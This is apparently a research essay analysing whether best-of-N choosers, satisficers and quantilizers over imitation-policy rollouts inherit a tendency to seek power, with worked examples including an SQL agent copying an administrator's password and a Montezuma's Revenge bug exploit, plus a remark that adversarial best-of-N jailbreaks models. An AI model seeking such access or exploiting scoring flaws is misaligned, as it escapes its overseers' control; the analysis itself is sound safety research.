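In every row the three chances of death add up to 1, apart from rounding. A chooser that ignores labels picks the ghost with a probability that depends only on the ghost's rank. The three columns are therefore the chances of picking the first, second and third-ranked endings, and the chooser always picks one of them. Averaged over the six objectives, Pac-Man dies a third of the time under every rule in the table, the same as if the chooser had picked an ending at random.

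So a gentler rule spreads the same total probability of survival more evenly across objectives, without lowering the average. The maximizer makes death certain under two objectives and impossible under four, whereas the satisficer gives it a probability of one half under four. A commenter on Turner and Tadepalli's announcement of their paper suggested comparing such totals over each orbit instead of counting objectives, partly because totals cannot produce the cycles that "most" comparisons can. In all seven rows, the total for survival is twice the total for death.

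A rule that optimizes less strongly may still be useful for other reasons, such as avoiding an extreme way of achieving a badly written objective. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that weaker optimization is likely to reduce performance too much to be an efficient safety measure, because it limits all of an agent's planning, including the planning its designers want.

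Batch size also matters, especially when there are many options. Suppose Pac-Man can choose between one ghost and 99 fruits, and the objective gives the ghost the highest score. A maximizer always picks the ghost. Best-of-10 with uniform draws picks it only if it appears in the batch, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. Since this objective is the most favourable to the ghost, no objective makes best-of-10 more likely to choose death than survival. The chooser would need at least 69 draws for any objective to make death the more likely result. With small batches, survival is more likely mainly because most of the draws are fruits, and the objective has little effect.

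The same effect appears with pass-or-fail scoring, where two endings score 10 and one scores 0. When the ghost was one of the two passing endings, the coin-tossing maximizer was equally likely to pick the ghost or a fruit. Best-of-2 picks the ghost with probability 4/9 in that case and a fruit with probability 5/9, because both draws sometimes land on the failing fruit. It strictly favours survival under all three arrangements of the scores.

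### What the uniform draw assumes

The best-of-$k$ proof depends on uniform draws at the step where the labels of the ghost and the cherry are swapped. The swap turns the batch (ghost, apple) into the batch (cherry, apple). With uniform draws, each of the nine possible batches has probability 1/9, so the swap only reorders them and the average over them stays the same. If the ghost were drawn less often than the cherry, these two batches would have different probabilities, and the first of the two properties would generally fail.

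Theorem A.13 doesn't extend to the general case, where a chooser may draw some options more often than others. Such a chooser's decisions depend on the options' chances of entering the batch as well as their expected utilities, so it is not EU-determined, even if it ranks the batch purely by expected utility. An imitation policy proposes rollouts unevenly in this way, since it produces what its demonstrators would probably have done.

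The definition of a satisficer makes a similar but less obvious assumption, that it chooses uniformly at random among all the options that pass. Many real procedures instead take the first acceptable option they find. Suppose a satisficer with threshold 3 always checks the ghost first, then the cherry, then the apple. It picks the ghost whenever the ghost scores 10 or 5, which is four objectives out of six. The conclusion of the theorem is then false, although the threshold and the scores are the same as before. An agent that keeps making attempts until one passes a test resembles this chooser, except that the order is random and depends on its policy. If each attempt were a uniform draw from $C$, the first to pass would be a uniform pick among the passing options, as the definition requires, but with any other policy it generally would not be.

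A uniform base distribution removes the part of a quantilizer that was supposed to make it safe. As MIRI describes the proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor, the base distribution might weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them. A system for curing cancer might find that it could reduce cancer rates by increasing some other fatal illness. This plan would score well, but a human would almost never carry it out, so the base distribution would give it very little weight. Seizing control of resources would get little weight for the same reason. A uniform base would give both plans as much probability as any ordinary one.

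An older objection to satisficing is that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since a maximizer is very good at reaching thresholds. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would avoid this if its base distribution gives very low probability to handing over to a maximizer, so the reply depends on the quality of the base distribution. Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and in cases where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

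Proposition A.11 therefore shows that ranking options and stopping short of the best one isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't refute Taylor's proposal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a large heap of apples in which only one is rotten. A random good-enough pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected each apple. This depends on having a trustworthy heap, and the remaining question is where one would come from. In Pac-Man's case, a uniform heap consists mostly of options in which Pac-Man survives, and whether that is good or bad depends on what one wants from Pac-Man.

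### Random outcomes and random actions

Under the theorem, even a chooser that picks outcomes at random tends to keep its options open. This chooser first picks a final result and then follows a policy that brings it about, so the theorem does not imply that a player who presses random buttons, and gets eaten, would also keep its options open. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to that between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

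The difference can be large in a longer maze. Suppose Pac-Man must pass ten forks in a row. At each fork, one turn leads to a ghost and the other leads on, and after the tenth fork he can pick any of 90 fruits. The game has 100 endings, ten with a ghost and 90 with a fruit. If he chooses an ending at random and steers towards it, he survives 90% of the time. If he instead turns at random at every fork, he survives with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%.

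The two numbers differ because all 90 fruits lie behind the same ten turns. A player heading for any of them must make those turns, which is why staying alive is useful for so many goals. But a random player has no destination and will rarely make all ten turns correctly.

The gap also appears with best-of-N. If a chooser draws ten endings uniformly and scores every fruit above every ghost, it is practically certain to find a fruit. If it instead draws ten rollouts from the player who turns at random, the chance that the player survives in even one of them is about 1%, so the chooser will nearly always have to pick among ten deaths. The maze, the objective and the ranking are the same in both cases. Random behaviour doesn't supply the uniform draws that the proposition requires, even though it might look like the most neutral policy possible.

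As with the first actions in Montezuma's Revenge, the result can reverse if the objective scores actions instead of final outcomes. Suppose the objective gives a separate score to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten turns, even if two sequences differ only in turns after Pac-Man has died. Drawing an outcome uniformly is then the same as turning at random. Of these sequences, 1,023 are fatal and one is safe, so the same theorem now yields a very strong tendency towards death. This matters in practice for a chooser that ranks rollouts, because the scores may depend on the actions in a transcript, the final state of the machine, or both.

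When the outcomes are final states, the uniform draw also assumes that the agent is skilled enough to reach whichever state is drawn. In Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli's random chooser picks one of the screens the player could see after 1,000 steps and then plays to reach it. It tends to leave the first room whatever the objective, because most of those screens lie outside. The DQN algorithm could not carry out most of these choices, because it explores too poorly to leave the room. In the SQL task, the equivalent chooser would pick a possible final state of the machine at random, most likely one with scrambled files and no useful query, and then find the commands that produce exactly that state. An agent asked for a faster query does not do this, since each of its N rollouts is an attempt at the task.

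## What changes when an imitation policy proposes the rollouts

On the SQL task, an imitation policy might produce thousands of ordinary query rewrites for every rollout in which the agent copies a password. Whether the best-of-N result still holds for such a policy depends on how uneven the sampling is, how many rollouts the chooser sees and how often rollouts repeat.

### Where the proof breaks

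Let $P(\tau)$ be the probability that the policy produces rollout $\tau$. A best-of-N chooser then picks from a set $X$ with probability

$$p_P(X \mid u) = \sum_{\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N} P(\tau_1)\cdots P(\tau_N)\; s(X;\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N,u),$$

where $s$ is the share of the batch's top scorers that lie in $X$. Suppose we swap the labels of two rollouts and swap their scores to match. The share $s$ stays the same, because the chooser responds only to scores. The probabilities in front of it do not, unless the policy samples the two rollouts equally often. In general we only have

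$$p_P(X \mid u) = p_{\phi\cdot P}(\phi\cdot X \mid \phi\cdot u),$$

where $\phi\cdot P$ is a policy that samples the two rollouts at each other's rates.

$\phi\cdot P$ and $P$ are the same policy under uniform sampling, but they generally differ when $P$ is an imitation policy. In that case only $P$ exists, because a designer who changes the scoring rule doesn't retrain the policy to match.

The difference can be very large. Suppose the policy produces rollout $a$ 98% of the time and rollout $b$ 1% of the time, and the chooser selects from two sampled rollouts. If $a$ has the highest score, the chooser picks it with probability $1 - 0.02^2$, or 99.96%. If $a$ and $b$ swap scores, the chooser picks $b$ with probability $1 - 0.99^2$, or 1.99%. Under uniform sampling, the two probabilities would be equal.

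The theorem can survive some unevenness, because its one-to-one version needs only an inequality. Suppose some swap $\phi$ maps A into B and satisfies

$$p(A \mid u) \le p(\phi\cdot A \mid \phi\cdot u) \quad \text{for every } u.$$

This inequality, applied once to $u$ and once to $\phi\cdot u$, can replace the two equalities in the argument from set copies. So if $u$ favours A, $\phi\cdot u$ still favours B. A policy that leans towards B can satisfy the inequality, but one that leans towards A generally can't. Imitating cautious demonstrators produces a policy that leans towards A.

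Turner has made the same point informally, arguing that one way to escape the theorems is to use a decision procedure with a built-in bias towards A. Turner's example is imitation learning, which favours the kind of behaviour in the demonstrations, and these don't contain wild grabs for power. Turner adds that you can't retarget imitation with a utility function, and that imitation seems far less likely to encourage catastrophic behaviour. But imitation is less flexible, since it can be hard to get even a perfect imitator to do a backflip if you can't do one yourself.

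Both remarks are about imitation without a chooser. Adding a chooser gives the system an objective again, though the objective has no effect when there is only one rollout (N = 1). With a large enough batch, the chooser selects by score from everything the policy can produce.

### One common rollout and two rare ones

Suppose the SQL agent can produce only three rollouts. In 98% of runs it only rewrites the query. In 1% it also backs up the original database, and in another 1% it also copies an administrator's password. The plain rewrite is A and the other two are B, since both keep extra options open. The chooser gives each rollout a different score, so there are six possible rankings. The numbers below are calculated from the definition of best-of-N and do not come from Turner and Tadepalli.

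If A has the highest score, the chooser picks it whenever it appears, with probability $1 - 0.02^N$. If A has the middle score, the chooser picks it when A appears and the higher-scoring B rollout doesn't, with probability $0.99^N - 0.01^N$. If A has the lowest score, the chooser picks it only when every draw is A, with probability $0.98^N$.

| N | Chance of A when it scores highest | When it scores in the middle | When it scores lowest | Rankings favouring A | Average chance of A |
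|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 6 of 6 | 98% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 90.4% | 81.7% | 6 of 6 | 90.7% |
| 34 | over 99.9% | 71.1% | 50.3% | 6 of 6 | 73.8% |
| 35 | over 99.9% | 70.3% | 49.3% | 4 of 6 | 73.2% |
| 68 | over 99.9% | 50.5% | 25.3% | 4 of 6 | 58.6% |
| 69 | over 99.9% | 49.98% | 24.8% | 2 of 6 | 58.3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 36.6% | 13.3% | 2 of 6 | 49.96% |

Up to N = 34, all six rankings favour A. Even a scoring rule that ranks the plain rewrite last usually selects it, because most batches contain nothing else. The count is therefore the same as for the chooser that picks A whatever its objective is. From N = 35 to 68, four rankings favour A. From N = 69 on, only two do, which restores the theorem's 2:1 ratio in favour of B.

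The rarer the B rollouts are, the larger the batch must be for the ratio to return. If each had a probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the chooser would need about 693,000 draws.

Some of these results are also close, which the count doesn't show. At N = 69, the chooser picks B more often than A under four of the six rankings, but under two of those four the split is only 50.02% to 49.98%. Averaged over all six, the chooser still picks A 58% of the time, and B doesn't overtake A until N = 100.

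A quantilizer that uses the same policy as its base distribution goes through the same stages. All six rankings favour A if the quantilizer samples from more than the top 4%. Four favour A if the fraction is between 2% and 4%, and two if it is below 2%.

### When no rollout repeats

In the table, A's average falls from 98% towards one third, even though the six rankings treat the three rollouts alike. The fall comes from repetition. Ninety copies of the plain rewrite are no more use to A than one copy, because they all have the same score. Across all permutations of the scores, each *distinct* rollout in a batch is equally likely to be the top scorer. The average chance of picking B is therefore

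$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{distinct B rollouts in the batch}}{\text{distinct rollouts in the batch}}\right].$$

If no rollout appears twice, this fraction is the share of the N draws that are in B. Each draw has a probability of being in B equal to B's base rate, so the average chance of picking a rollout in B equals the base rate at every N. If 2% of the policy's rollouts are option-preserving, the chooser picks one 2% of the time on average, whether N is 1 or 1,000. We can call this property base-rate neutrality.

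Long rollouts rarely repeat exactly. If no single rollout has a probability above one in a million, then a batch of ten, which has 45 pairs of draws, contains a repeat with probability at most 45 in a million. The average therefore differs from the base rate by at most 45 in a million.

Neutrality also limits how many objectives can favour B. Suppose every rollout is in either A or B, so an objective favours B only if it gives B more than half the probability. If more than 4% of the permuted objectives favoured B, B's average probability would be above the 2% that neutrality allows. So at most 4% favour B, and most now favour A.

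Turner and Tadepalli's theorem gives a similar answer in a special case. Suppose the policy has 100,000 equally likely rollouts, with 98,000 in A and 2,000 in B. A then contains 49 copies of B, so the theorem, applied with A and B exchanged, implies that at most one objective in 50 favours B.

In both this example and the table, 98% of the policy's rollouts are in A, but with a large batch the two counts lead to opposite conclusions. Which count applies depends on what the chooser scores. If it scores whole transcripts, two rewrites that differ only in a comment are different rollouts and can have different scores. If it scores only the final state of the machine, thousands of transcripts may lead to the same state and share one score, which is closer to the table.

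Repeats are also more common in turn-level selection, where the candidates are single actions. Suppose six of eight candidates are the same command and the other two differ from it and from each other. Averaged over permutations of the scores, the chooser picks the common command one third of the time, even though it makes up three quarters of the candidates. Selection with arbitrary scores would therefore push the agent towards less typical actions.

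Base-rate neutrality also fits the Pac-Man results under uniform draws, where every rule gave the same average chance of survival as a single random draw. The tendency to survive was present in the draws before they were ranked. An imitation policy instead draws rollouts that reflect its demonstrators' habits.

This describes the average over permutations, but a designer uses only one scoring rule. Scores that favour B can raise its chance far above the base rate. Scores can also matter when neutral between A and B. Turner points out that a quantilizer isn't safe just because its base distribution is safe overall. People would probably keep resampling until they got an interesting plan, so the interesting plans also have to be safe.

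Suppose 97% of an agent's rollouts fail the task, 2% succeed in the ordinary way, and 1% succeed while also copying a password. Suppose also that the scoring rule always puts successes above failures, and that we permute only the scores of the successes. By the same averaging argument, whenever the batch contains a success, the average chance that the chooser picks a password-copying rollout is one in three, even though such rollouts make up only 1% of the policy's output. A low overall rate of power-seeking is therefore reassuring only if the rate is also low among successful rollouts.

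### Policies that keep the tendency

Turner suspected that the quantilizer result doesn't need a uniform base distribution. In a footnote to an informal account of the theorems, Turner conjectures that it holds whenever the base distribution gives enough probability to B. Turner and Tadepalli state the condition formally as

$$\min_{b \in B} P(b) \ge \max_{a \in A} P(a).$$

Every option in B must be at least as likely as every option in A. The paper does not prove the conjecture.

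We can prove the conjecture, including for best-of-N, when A is a single certain outcome and there are no ties. Let $a$ be the option in A. If some B option has a higher score than $a$ and is at least as likely, the chooser picks it at least as often as $a$. So an objective can favour A only if $a$ outscores every option in B. Suppose we swap the scores of $a$ and one of the B options, $b_i$. Then $b_i$ takes $a$'s old place in the ranking and is at least as likely as $a$, so the inequality from the start of the section holds and the new objective favours B. Each swap puts a different B option ahead of the rest of A and B, so no two swaps can produce the same objective. If B has $n$ options, the full factor of $n$ therefore still holds.

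The one-to-one tendency still holds for best-of-N under a weaker condition. If we can pair each A rollout with its own B rollout that the policy samples at least as often, and there are no ties, then at least as many objectives in every orbit favour B as favour A. For example, suppose the A rollouts have probabilities of 10% and 30%, and the B rollouts 12%, 13% and 35%. Turner and Tadepalli's condition fails because the 30% A rollout is more common than two of the B rollouts, but we can still pair 10% with 12% and 30% with 35%.

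To see why, we can exchange the scores within every pair at once. In the pair where the A rollout has a probability of 10% and the B rollout 12%, we randomly label each B draw "matched" or "spare", so that a matched draw has a probability of 10% and a spare draw 2%. In any batch, we then replace each A draw with a matched B draw and each matched B draw with an A draw, and leave the spare draws unchanged. We do the same for the other pairs. The new batch is exactly as likely as the old one, because each replacement has the same probability as the draw it replaces.

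Now suppose an A rollout won the old batch under the old scores. In the new batch, its partner has that winning score under the new scores. Only a spare draw could beat the partner, since every other draw's score is unchanged. Spare draws are also B rollouts from the pairing, so B wins either way. Each batch that A wins under the old scores therefore has an equally likely counterpart that B wins under the new ones, which gives the inequality required for the one-to-one tendency.

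The pairing condition is demanding because, summed over all pairs, it requires the policy to already produce B rollouts at least as often as A rollouts. Backing up a database might meet the condition if the demonstrators were careful engineers, but copying passwords would meet it only if the demonstrators did so routinely. The argument also works in reverse. If every B rollout has a partner in A that is at least as common, then at least as many objectives favour A as favour B.

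The condition isn't necessary, though. The policy with one common rollout and two rare ones fails it, because neither rare rollout is as common as the plain rewrite, but the 2:1 ratio still returns at N = 69.

### What the policy never proposes

A chooser can only pick a rollout that is in its batch. Turner illustrates the same limit with a Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The agent chooses between three actions, which lead to candy, chocolate and a hug. With 100 trials, it almost certainly tries all three and learns to take whichever one has the reward, so changing the reward retargets it.

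Turner then imagines a trillion actions, of which two lead to chocolate and the rest are split evenly between candy and the hug. A reward for chocolate now has almost no effect, because the agent is extremely unlikely to find either of the two actions. With unlimited training it would find them eventually, and the theorem would apply again.

The same arithmetic applies to a chooser that ranks randomly proposed actions. Here A is the hug, and B is candy and chocolate. If the three results were equally likely to be proposed, four of the six rankings would favour B, a 2:1 ratio. But with 1,000 random actions, the chance that any of them leads to chocolate is about two in a billion. The choice then depends only on whether candy scores above the hug, which it does in three of the six rankings. The 2:1 ratio returns only after about 350 billion draws.

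Turner suggests counting only the outcomes that the agent knows how to bring about when a planner has limited abilities. The theorem can still apply if the power-seeking outcomes in that smaller set contain enough copies of the others. For an imitation policy, which outcomes belong in the set depends on the batch size. A language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, so hardly any rollout is strictly impossible. But a chooser that sees only ten rollouts almost certainly won't see one with a probability of one in a billion.

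Montezuma's Revenge is a real example of both a narrow and a wide search. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, avoid an enemy and climb a third ladder just to reach the first key. DQN, which explored by occasionally taking a random action, still scored 0 after 200 million frames of training.

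Turner and Tadepalli conclude from this zero score that DQN cannot be retargeted. They infer that the agent never picks up the key, which it needs to reach the other items. Training therefore goes the same way whatever reward a designer assigns to a sword or a torch.

"Never" is slightly too strong. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), a DQN agent with no exploration bonus had entered two rooms after 50 million frames, so it must have picked up the key at least once. An agent with an exploration bonus had entered 15. The agent without the bonus may have entered the second room by chance without learning to go there, so Turner and Tadepalli's conclusion about the trained policy may still be right. But a chooser that ranks rollouts can select a single lucky run if the batch contains one.

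Go-Explore records the places it has reached, returns to one and explores from there. In *Go-Explore* (2019), its search phase averaged 57,439 points on a version of Montezuma's Revenge without randomness. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that a later version could substantially beat the human world record of 1.2 million. If an algorithm can find both the key and a sword, we can direct it to either one by swapping their rewards.

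But a wider search doesn't always preserve options. In *First return, then explore*, one variant of the algorithm learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster, because the game doesn't penalize losing them. It often reached the treasure room with no lives to spare, and a software bug then kept it from reaching the next level.

The 2019 version also found a bug called the treasure room curse. In 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level, the highest-scoring trajectory exploited this bug, and the researchers had to filter out such trajectories before using the best of the rest to train a more robust policy. Taking the highest-scoring trajectory from each run is much like best-of-N with a very wide-ranging proposer. Few ordinary players knew about the bug, so a policy that imitated them would probably almost never trigger it, and choosing the highest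 score would usually have selected an ordinary good game.

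## How far selection can amplify rare rollouts

When rollouts don't repeat and the scores are unrelated to power-seeking, selection leaves the average rate of power-seeking at the policy's base rate. A score that favours power-seeking rollouts can raise the rate, by an amount that depends on the selection rule. The increase has a fixed cap for best-of-N choosers and quantilizers, but not for a chooser that keeps sampling until a rollout passes.

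### Caps for best-of-N and quantilizers

Let $e$ be the base rate of power-seeking, meaning the probability that a single rollout from the imitation policy seeks power. A best-of-N chooser can pick a power-seeking rollout only if its batch contains one. Each draw is an ordinary rollout with probability $1-e$, so

$$P(\text{chooser picks a power-seeking rollout}) \le 1-(1-e)^N \le Ne.$$

If 1 in 10,000 rollouts is power-seeking, the chance of selecting one is at most about 1% from a batch of 100, 9.5% from a batch of 1,000 and 63% from a batch of 10,000. This limit applies to each choice separately, so an agent that makes 1,000 best-of-100 choices a day could still select about ten power-seeking rollouts daily.

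The chooser reaches the cap when every power-seeking rollout outscores every ordinary one. For other rankings, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities. If no two rollouts have the same score, best-of-N picks rollout $y$ with probability

$$F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N,$$

where $F(y)$ is the chance that a fresh rollout scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. Suppose 1% of the policy's rollouts are ordinary ones that outscore all the power-seeking ones, and the power-seeking ones outscore everything else. The chance of picking a power-seeking rollout is then $0.99^N - 0.9899^N$. This is 0.37% for a batch of 100, but only about 4 in a million for a batch of 1,000, which is below the base rate. The larger batch helps because it almost always contains one of the better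 ordinary rollouts.

Testing the scores on typical rollouts won't rule out the worst case. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study best-of-N with an imperfect reward model (a learned scoring rule), whose quality they measure by its average squared error on responses drawn from the base policy. Rare rollouts barely affect this average. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores every ordinary rollout correctly but gives a 1 to power-seeking rollouts that deserve a 0. If 1 in 10,000 rollouts is power-seeking, the average squared error is 0.0001. But if ordinary rollouts all score below 1, best-of-N picks a power-seeking rollout whenever the batch contains one. Huang and colleagues prove that errors in the reward model can make best-of-N perform worse once N passes a critical size.

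Some people cause the worst case deliberately. Beirami and colleagues point out that best-of-N with an adversarial score is an effective way to jailbreak a language model, that is, to get it to give answers its safety training was meant to prevent.

A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction $q$ of the policy's output has an even simpler cap, $e/q$. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves it for single actions, and the same proof works for rollouts. The cap holds because a quantilizer, by definition, never makes a rollout more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the policy. With $e$ at 0.01% and $q$ at 1%, the chance of picking a power-seeking rollout is at most 1%. With $q$ at 0.01%, the cap rises to 100%, because the top fraction could consist entirely of power-seeking rollouts.

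The quantilizer's cap also limits expected harm when some rollouts are more harmful than others. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that a quantilizer with $q$ at 10% has an expected harm of at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one with $q$ at 1% at most 100 times. This follows from the cap on each rollout, provided that harm is never negative. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee. If no rollout may become more than $1/q$ times as likely, the best way to raise the expected score is to start with the highest-scoring rollouts and give each one $1/q$ times its base probability until the total reaches 1.

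All these caps depend on $e$, which designers have to estimate. If 3,000 test rollouts contain no power-seeking, then $e$ is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and the cap for best-of-100 is 9.5%. Lowering that cap to 1% takes about 30,000 test rollouts without power-seeking. The test tasks must also resemble the real ones, and whoever reads the rollouts must recognise power-seeking.

### Sampling until something passes

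An agent that keeps trying until an attempt passes a test behaves much like a satisficer. Beirami and colleagues call this procedure rewind-and-repeat, and they find that it raises scores more than best-of-N does for the same amount of computation. If $w$ is the policy's pass rate, the accepted rollouts have the distribution

$$\pi_{\text{pass}}(\tau) = \begin{cases} \pi(\tau)/w & \text{if } \tau \text{ passes,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

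If a fraction $w$ of rollouts pass the threshold, each passing rollout becomes $1/w$ times as likely. The chooser therefore behaves like a quantilizer with $q = w$, except that the designer sets only the threshold, and $w$ then depends on how hard the task is. Since $w$ can be arbitrarily low, this rule has no fixed cap on amplification.

Suppose the task is nearly impossible with the permissions the agent has, so a safe rollout passes only once in 100,000 samples, whereas 90% of power-seeking rollouts pass. At the base rate of 1 power-seeking rollout in 10,000, a million samples contain about 100 power-seeking rollouts, of which 90 pass, and about 10 safe rollouts that pass. So 90% of the accepted rollouts are power-seeking. On an easy task where one sample in ten is a safe pass, less than 0.1% of the accepted rollouts would be power-seeking under the same policy and selection rule.

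Turner's warning that interesting plans have to be safe too, made in a comment under an informal post about satisficers, applies directly here. The relevant quantity is the rate of power-seeking conditional on success,

$$P(\text{power-seeking} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{e\,p}{e\,p + s},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of power-seeking rollouts that pass and $s$ is the probability that a sample is both safe and passes. Measuring it directly is expensive on hard tasks, because 100 passing rollouts would take about a million samples.

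Limiting the number of attempts restores a cap on amplification, but not a very useful one. If the agent gives up after 100 attempts, it delivers a power-seeking rollout only about 0.9% of the time, but it delivers any rollout only about 1% of the time, and 90% of the rollouts it delivers are still power-seeking. If the user restarts the agent after every failure, the limit has no effect.

The number of attempts can at least warn us that a success was rare. Beirami and colleagues prove that if the first success comes on attempt $M$, the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/(M-1)$ is an unbiased estimate of $\log(1/w)$. A success on the first attempt gives an estimate of 0, and one on the hundredth gives 5.2. The estimate from a single run is noisy, but we could use a log of many similar tasks to find where the agent relied on very rare rollouts.

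### Why KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee

The usual measure of how far selection moves a policy is the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_N}\left[\log\frac{\pi_N(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\right],$$

where $\pi_N$ is now the distribution of the rollouts that the chooser picks. The ratio inside the logarithm is the factor by which selection made a rollout more likely, and the KL divergence averages its logarithm over the chosen rollouts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If selection made every chosen rollout 100 times as likely, the divergence would be 4.6 nats.

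Many papers state that the KL divergence of best-of-N is exactly $\log N - (N-1)/N$. To derive this formula, replace each rollout by its rank, expressed as a number $v$ between 0 and 1. A single draw has a uniformly distributed rank, and the best of $N$ draws has density $Nv^{N-1}$, so the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 Nv^{N-1}\log(Nv^{N-1})\,dv = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula gives only an upper bound, because its derivation assumes that no rollout repeats. If a policy has two equally likely outputs, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact for long rollouts. If no rollout has a probability above one in a million, the error for a batch of 100 is at most 0.02 nats.

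A KL bound limits rare behaviour only loosely. Raising the rate of power-seeking from $e$ to $r$ costs at least

$$r\log\frac{r}{e} + (1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{1-e}$$

nats. Going from 1 in 10,000 to 30% costs about 2.2 nats, which is well within the 3.6 nats that the formula gives for best-of-100. The direct cap shows that best-of-100 can't get beyond 1%, but someone who knew only the KL bound could not rule out 47%.

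| N | Direct cap on power-seeking | KL bound, in nats | Highest rate the KL bound permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.4 | 21% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.6 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 5.9 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8.2 | 92% |

The gap arises because the KL divergence is a total over all rollouts and doesn't show which ones became more likely. Nearly all of the 3.6 nats for best-of-100 come from favouring high-scoring ordinary rollouts over low-scoring ones. Even in the worst case, raising power-seeking from 0.01% to 1% accounts for only about 0.04 nats. Beirami and colleagues suggest that risk-management teams could use their bound to guarantee that a model stays close to a safe reference policy. For rare and serious behaviour, the direct cap would be much more useful to them.

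Huang and colleagues use a stricter measure, which averages the factor instead of its logarithm. For best-of-100 with rollouts that don't repeat, this average is about 50, which would limit the power-seeking rate to at most 7%. Their alternative to best-of-N, InferenceTimePessimism, penalises a high average factor. They prove that its performance does not degrade as N grows, because beyond a certain point extra samples no longer push it towards higher scores.

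A selection rule can have lower KL divergence from the policy than another rule and still amplify rare rollouts more. If rollouts don't repeat, best-of-99 and a quantilizer with $q$ at 2% both choose a rollout that beats a fresh one from the policy 99% of the time. Best-of-99 has the lower KL divergence, 3.6 nats against 3.9, but it can make a rare rollout up to 99 times as likely, compared with 50 times for the quantilizer.

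### Selection repeated over turns and training rounds

In turn-level selection, each turn makes an action at most N times as likely, by the same argument as for whole rollouts. The probability of a rollout is a product over turns, and selection doesn't change the environment's factors, so after $T$ turns

$$P_N(\tau) \le N^T P(\tau).$$

Choosing among four candidates at each of ten turns can amplify a rollout's probability by a worst-case factor of 4^10, or about a million. Choosing once among four finished rollouts can amplify it by a factor of at most 4.

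Amplification can approach the full $N^T$ only if the plan has an unlikely action at every turn. Suppose copying the administrator's password in the SQL task takes three unlikely steps, each with a 1% chance once the previous ones have happened. The policy then completes all three in one rollout in a million. Best-of-8 on whole rollouts raises this to at most 8 in a million. Turn-level selection with eight candidates can raise the chance of each step to 7.7% and the chance of completing all three to about 0.05%, roughly 460 times the base rate. If the plan needs just one unlikely step, the factor is about 8.

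The selector also has to favour each step when it comes up. Bhandari and colleagues prompt their selector to choose the action most likely to make genuine progress towards completing the task. Opening a file of passwords might count as progress if the agent is stuck without access, even if nobody would score the finished rollout highly.

The KL bound also weakens over a long run. Beirami and colleagues show that when selection happens block by block, the bound is the single-choice bound times the expected number of blocks. With eight candidates per turn, each turn adds 1.2 nats to the bound. Raising power-seeking from a base rate of 1 in 10,000 to certainty requires a KL divergence of 9.2 nats, so after eight turns the bound allows any rate of power-seeking.

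Training can compound selection in the same way. Developers sometimes train a model on the winners of best-of-N, as Llama 2's developers did, and can then select from the new model's output. *BOND* (2024) describes a method that repeats this process. Its premise is that applying best-of-N to a best-of-N policy is the same as applying best-of-$N^2$ to the original policy, since the best of N group winners is the best of all the groups' members. After $k$ rounds, the policy matches best-of-$N^k$. Four rounds with ten candidates each are equivalent to best-of-10,000, for which the cap on power-seeking is 63%. The chooser still never compares more than ten rollouts at a time.

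This equivalence requires the same ranking in every round and a model that reproduces the winners' distribution exactly. A real model learns from a finite sample. If it trains on 1,000 winners of best-of-10, the sample contains on average about one power-seeking rollout in the worst case, and quite possibly none. But a learned model can give some probability to behaviour that never appeared in its training data, which is also a problem for the original imitation policy.

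### When the imitator differs from the demonstrators

Every cap so far depends on the imitator's base rate, which can be higher than the demonstrators'. In the earlier example with ten thousand demonstrations, up to about 0.4% of the imitator's runs could be of a kind that the demonstrators never produce and still satisfy Foster and colleagues' guarantee. Best-of-100 could raise that share to nearly a third.

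*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for reinforcement learning, in which training on rewards changes the policy itself. Developers often penalize or limit the policy's KL divergence from a base policy that imitates people. They hope that a policy close to the base policy will also behave much like those people.

However, KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, can be infinite between two policies that are both close to a third. Suppose the demonstrators never copy passwords and the imitator does so once in 10,000 runs. Imitation training reduces the divergence from the demonstrators to the imitator, which here is only about 0.0001 nats. A new policy identical to the imitator has a divergence of 0 from it, but the divergence from the new policy to the demonstrators is infinite because the policy sometimes does something they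 never do. Cohen and colleagues prove that this last divergence can be infinite however small the first two are.

Their main theorem explains why even an ideal imitator would leave such openings. The imitator is Bayesian, meaning it keeps many candidate models of the demonstrators and weights each by how well it has predicted them so far. It considers every model a computer program can express, and before seeing any data it gives a program of length $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. This idealised method is called Solomonoff induction.

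Now consider an event $E$ that has never happened before, and let $\nu$ be any of the candidate models. Another model, $\nu'$, behaves exactly like $\nu$ until $E$ occurs and then switches to pursuing an objective $U$ almost optimally. The program for $\nu'$ is longer by at most

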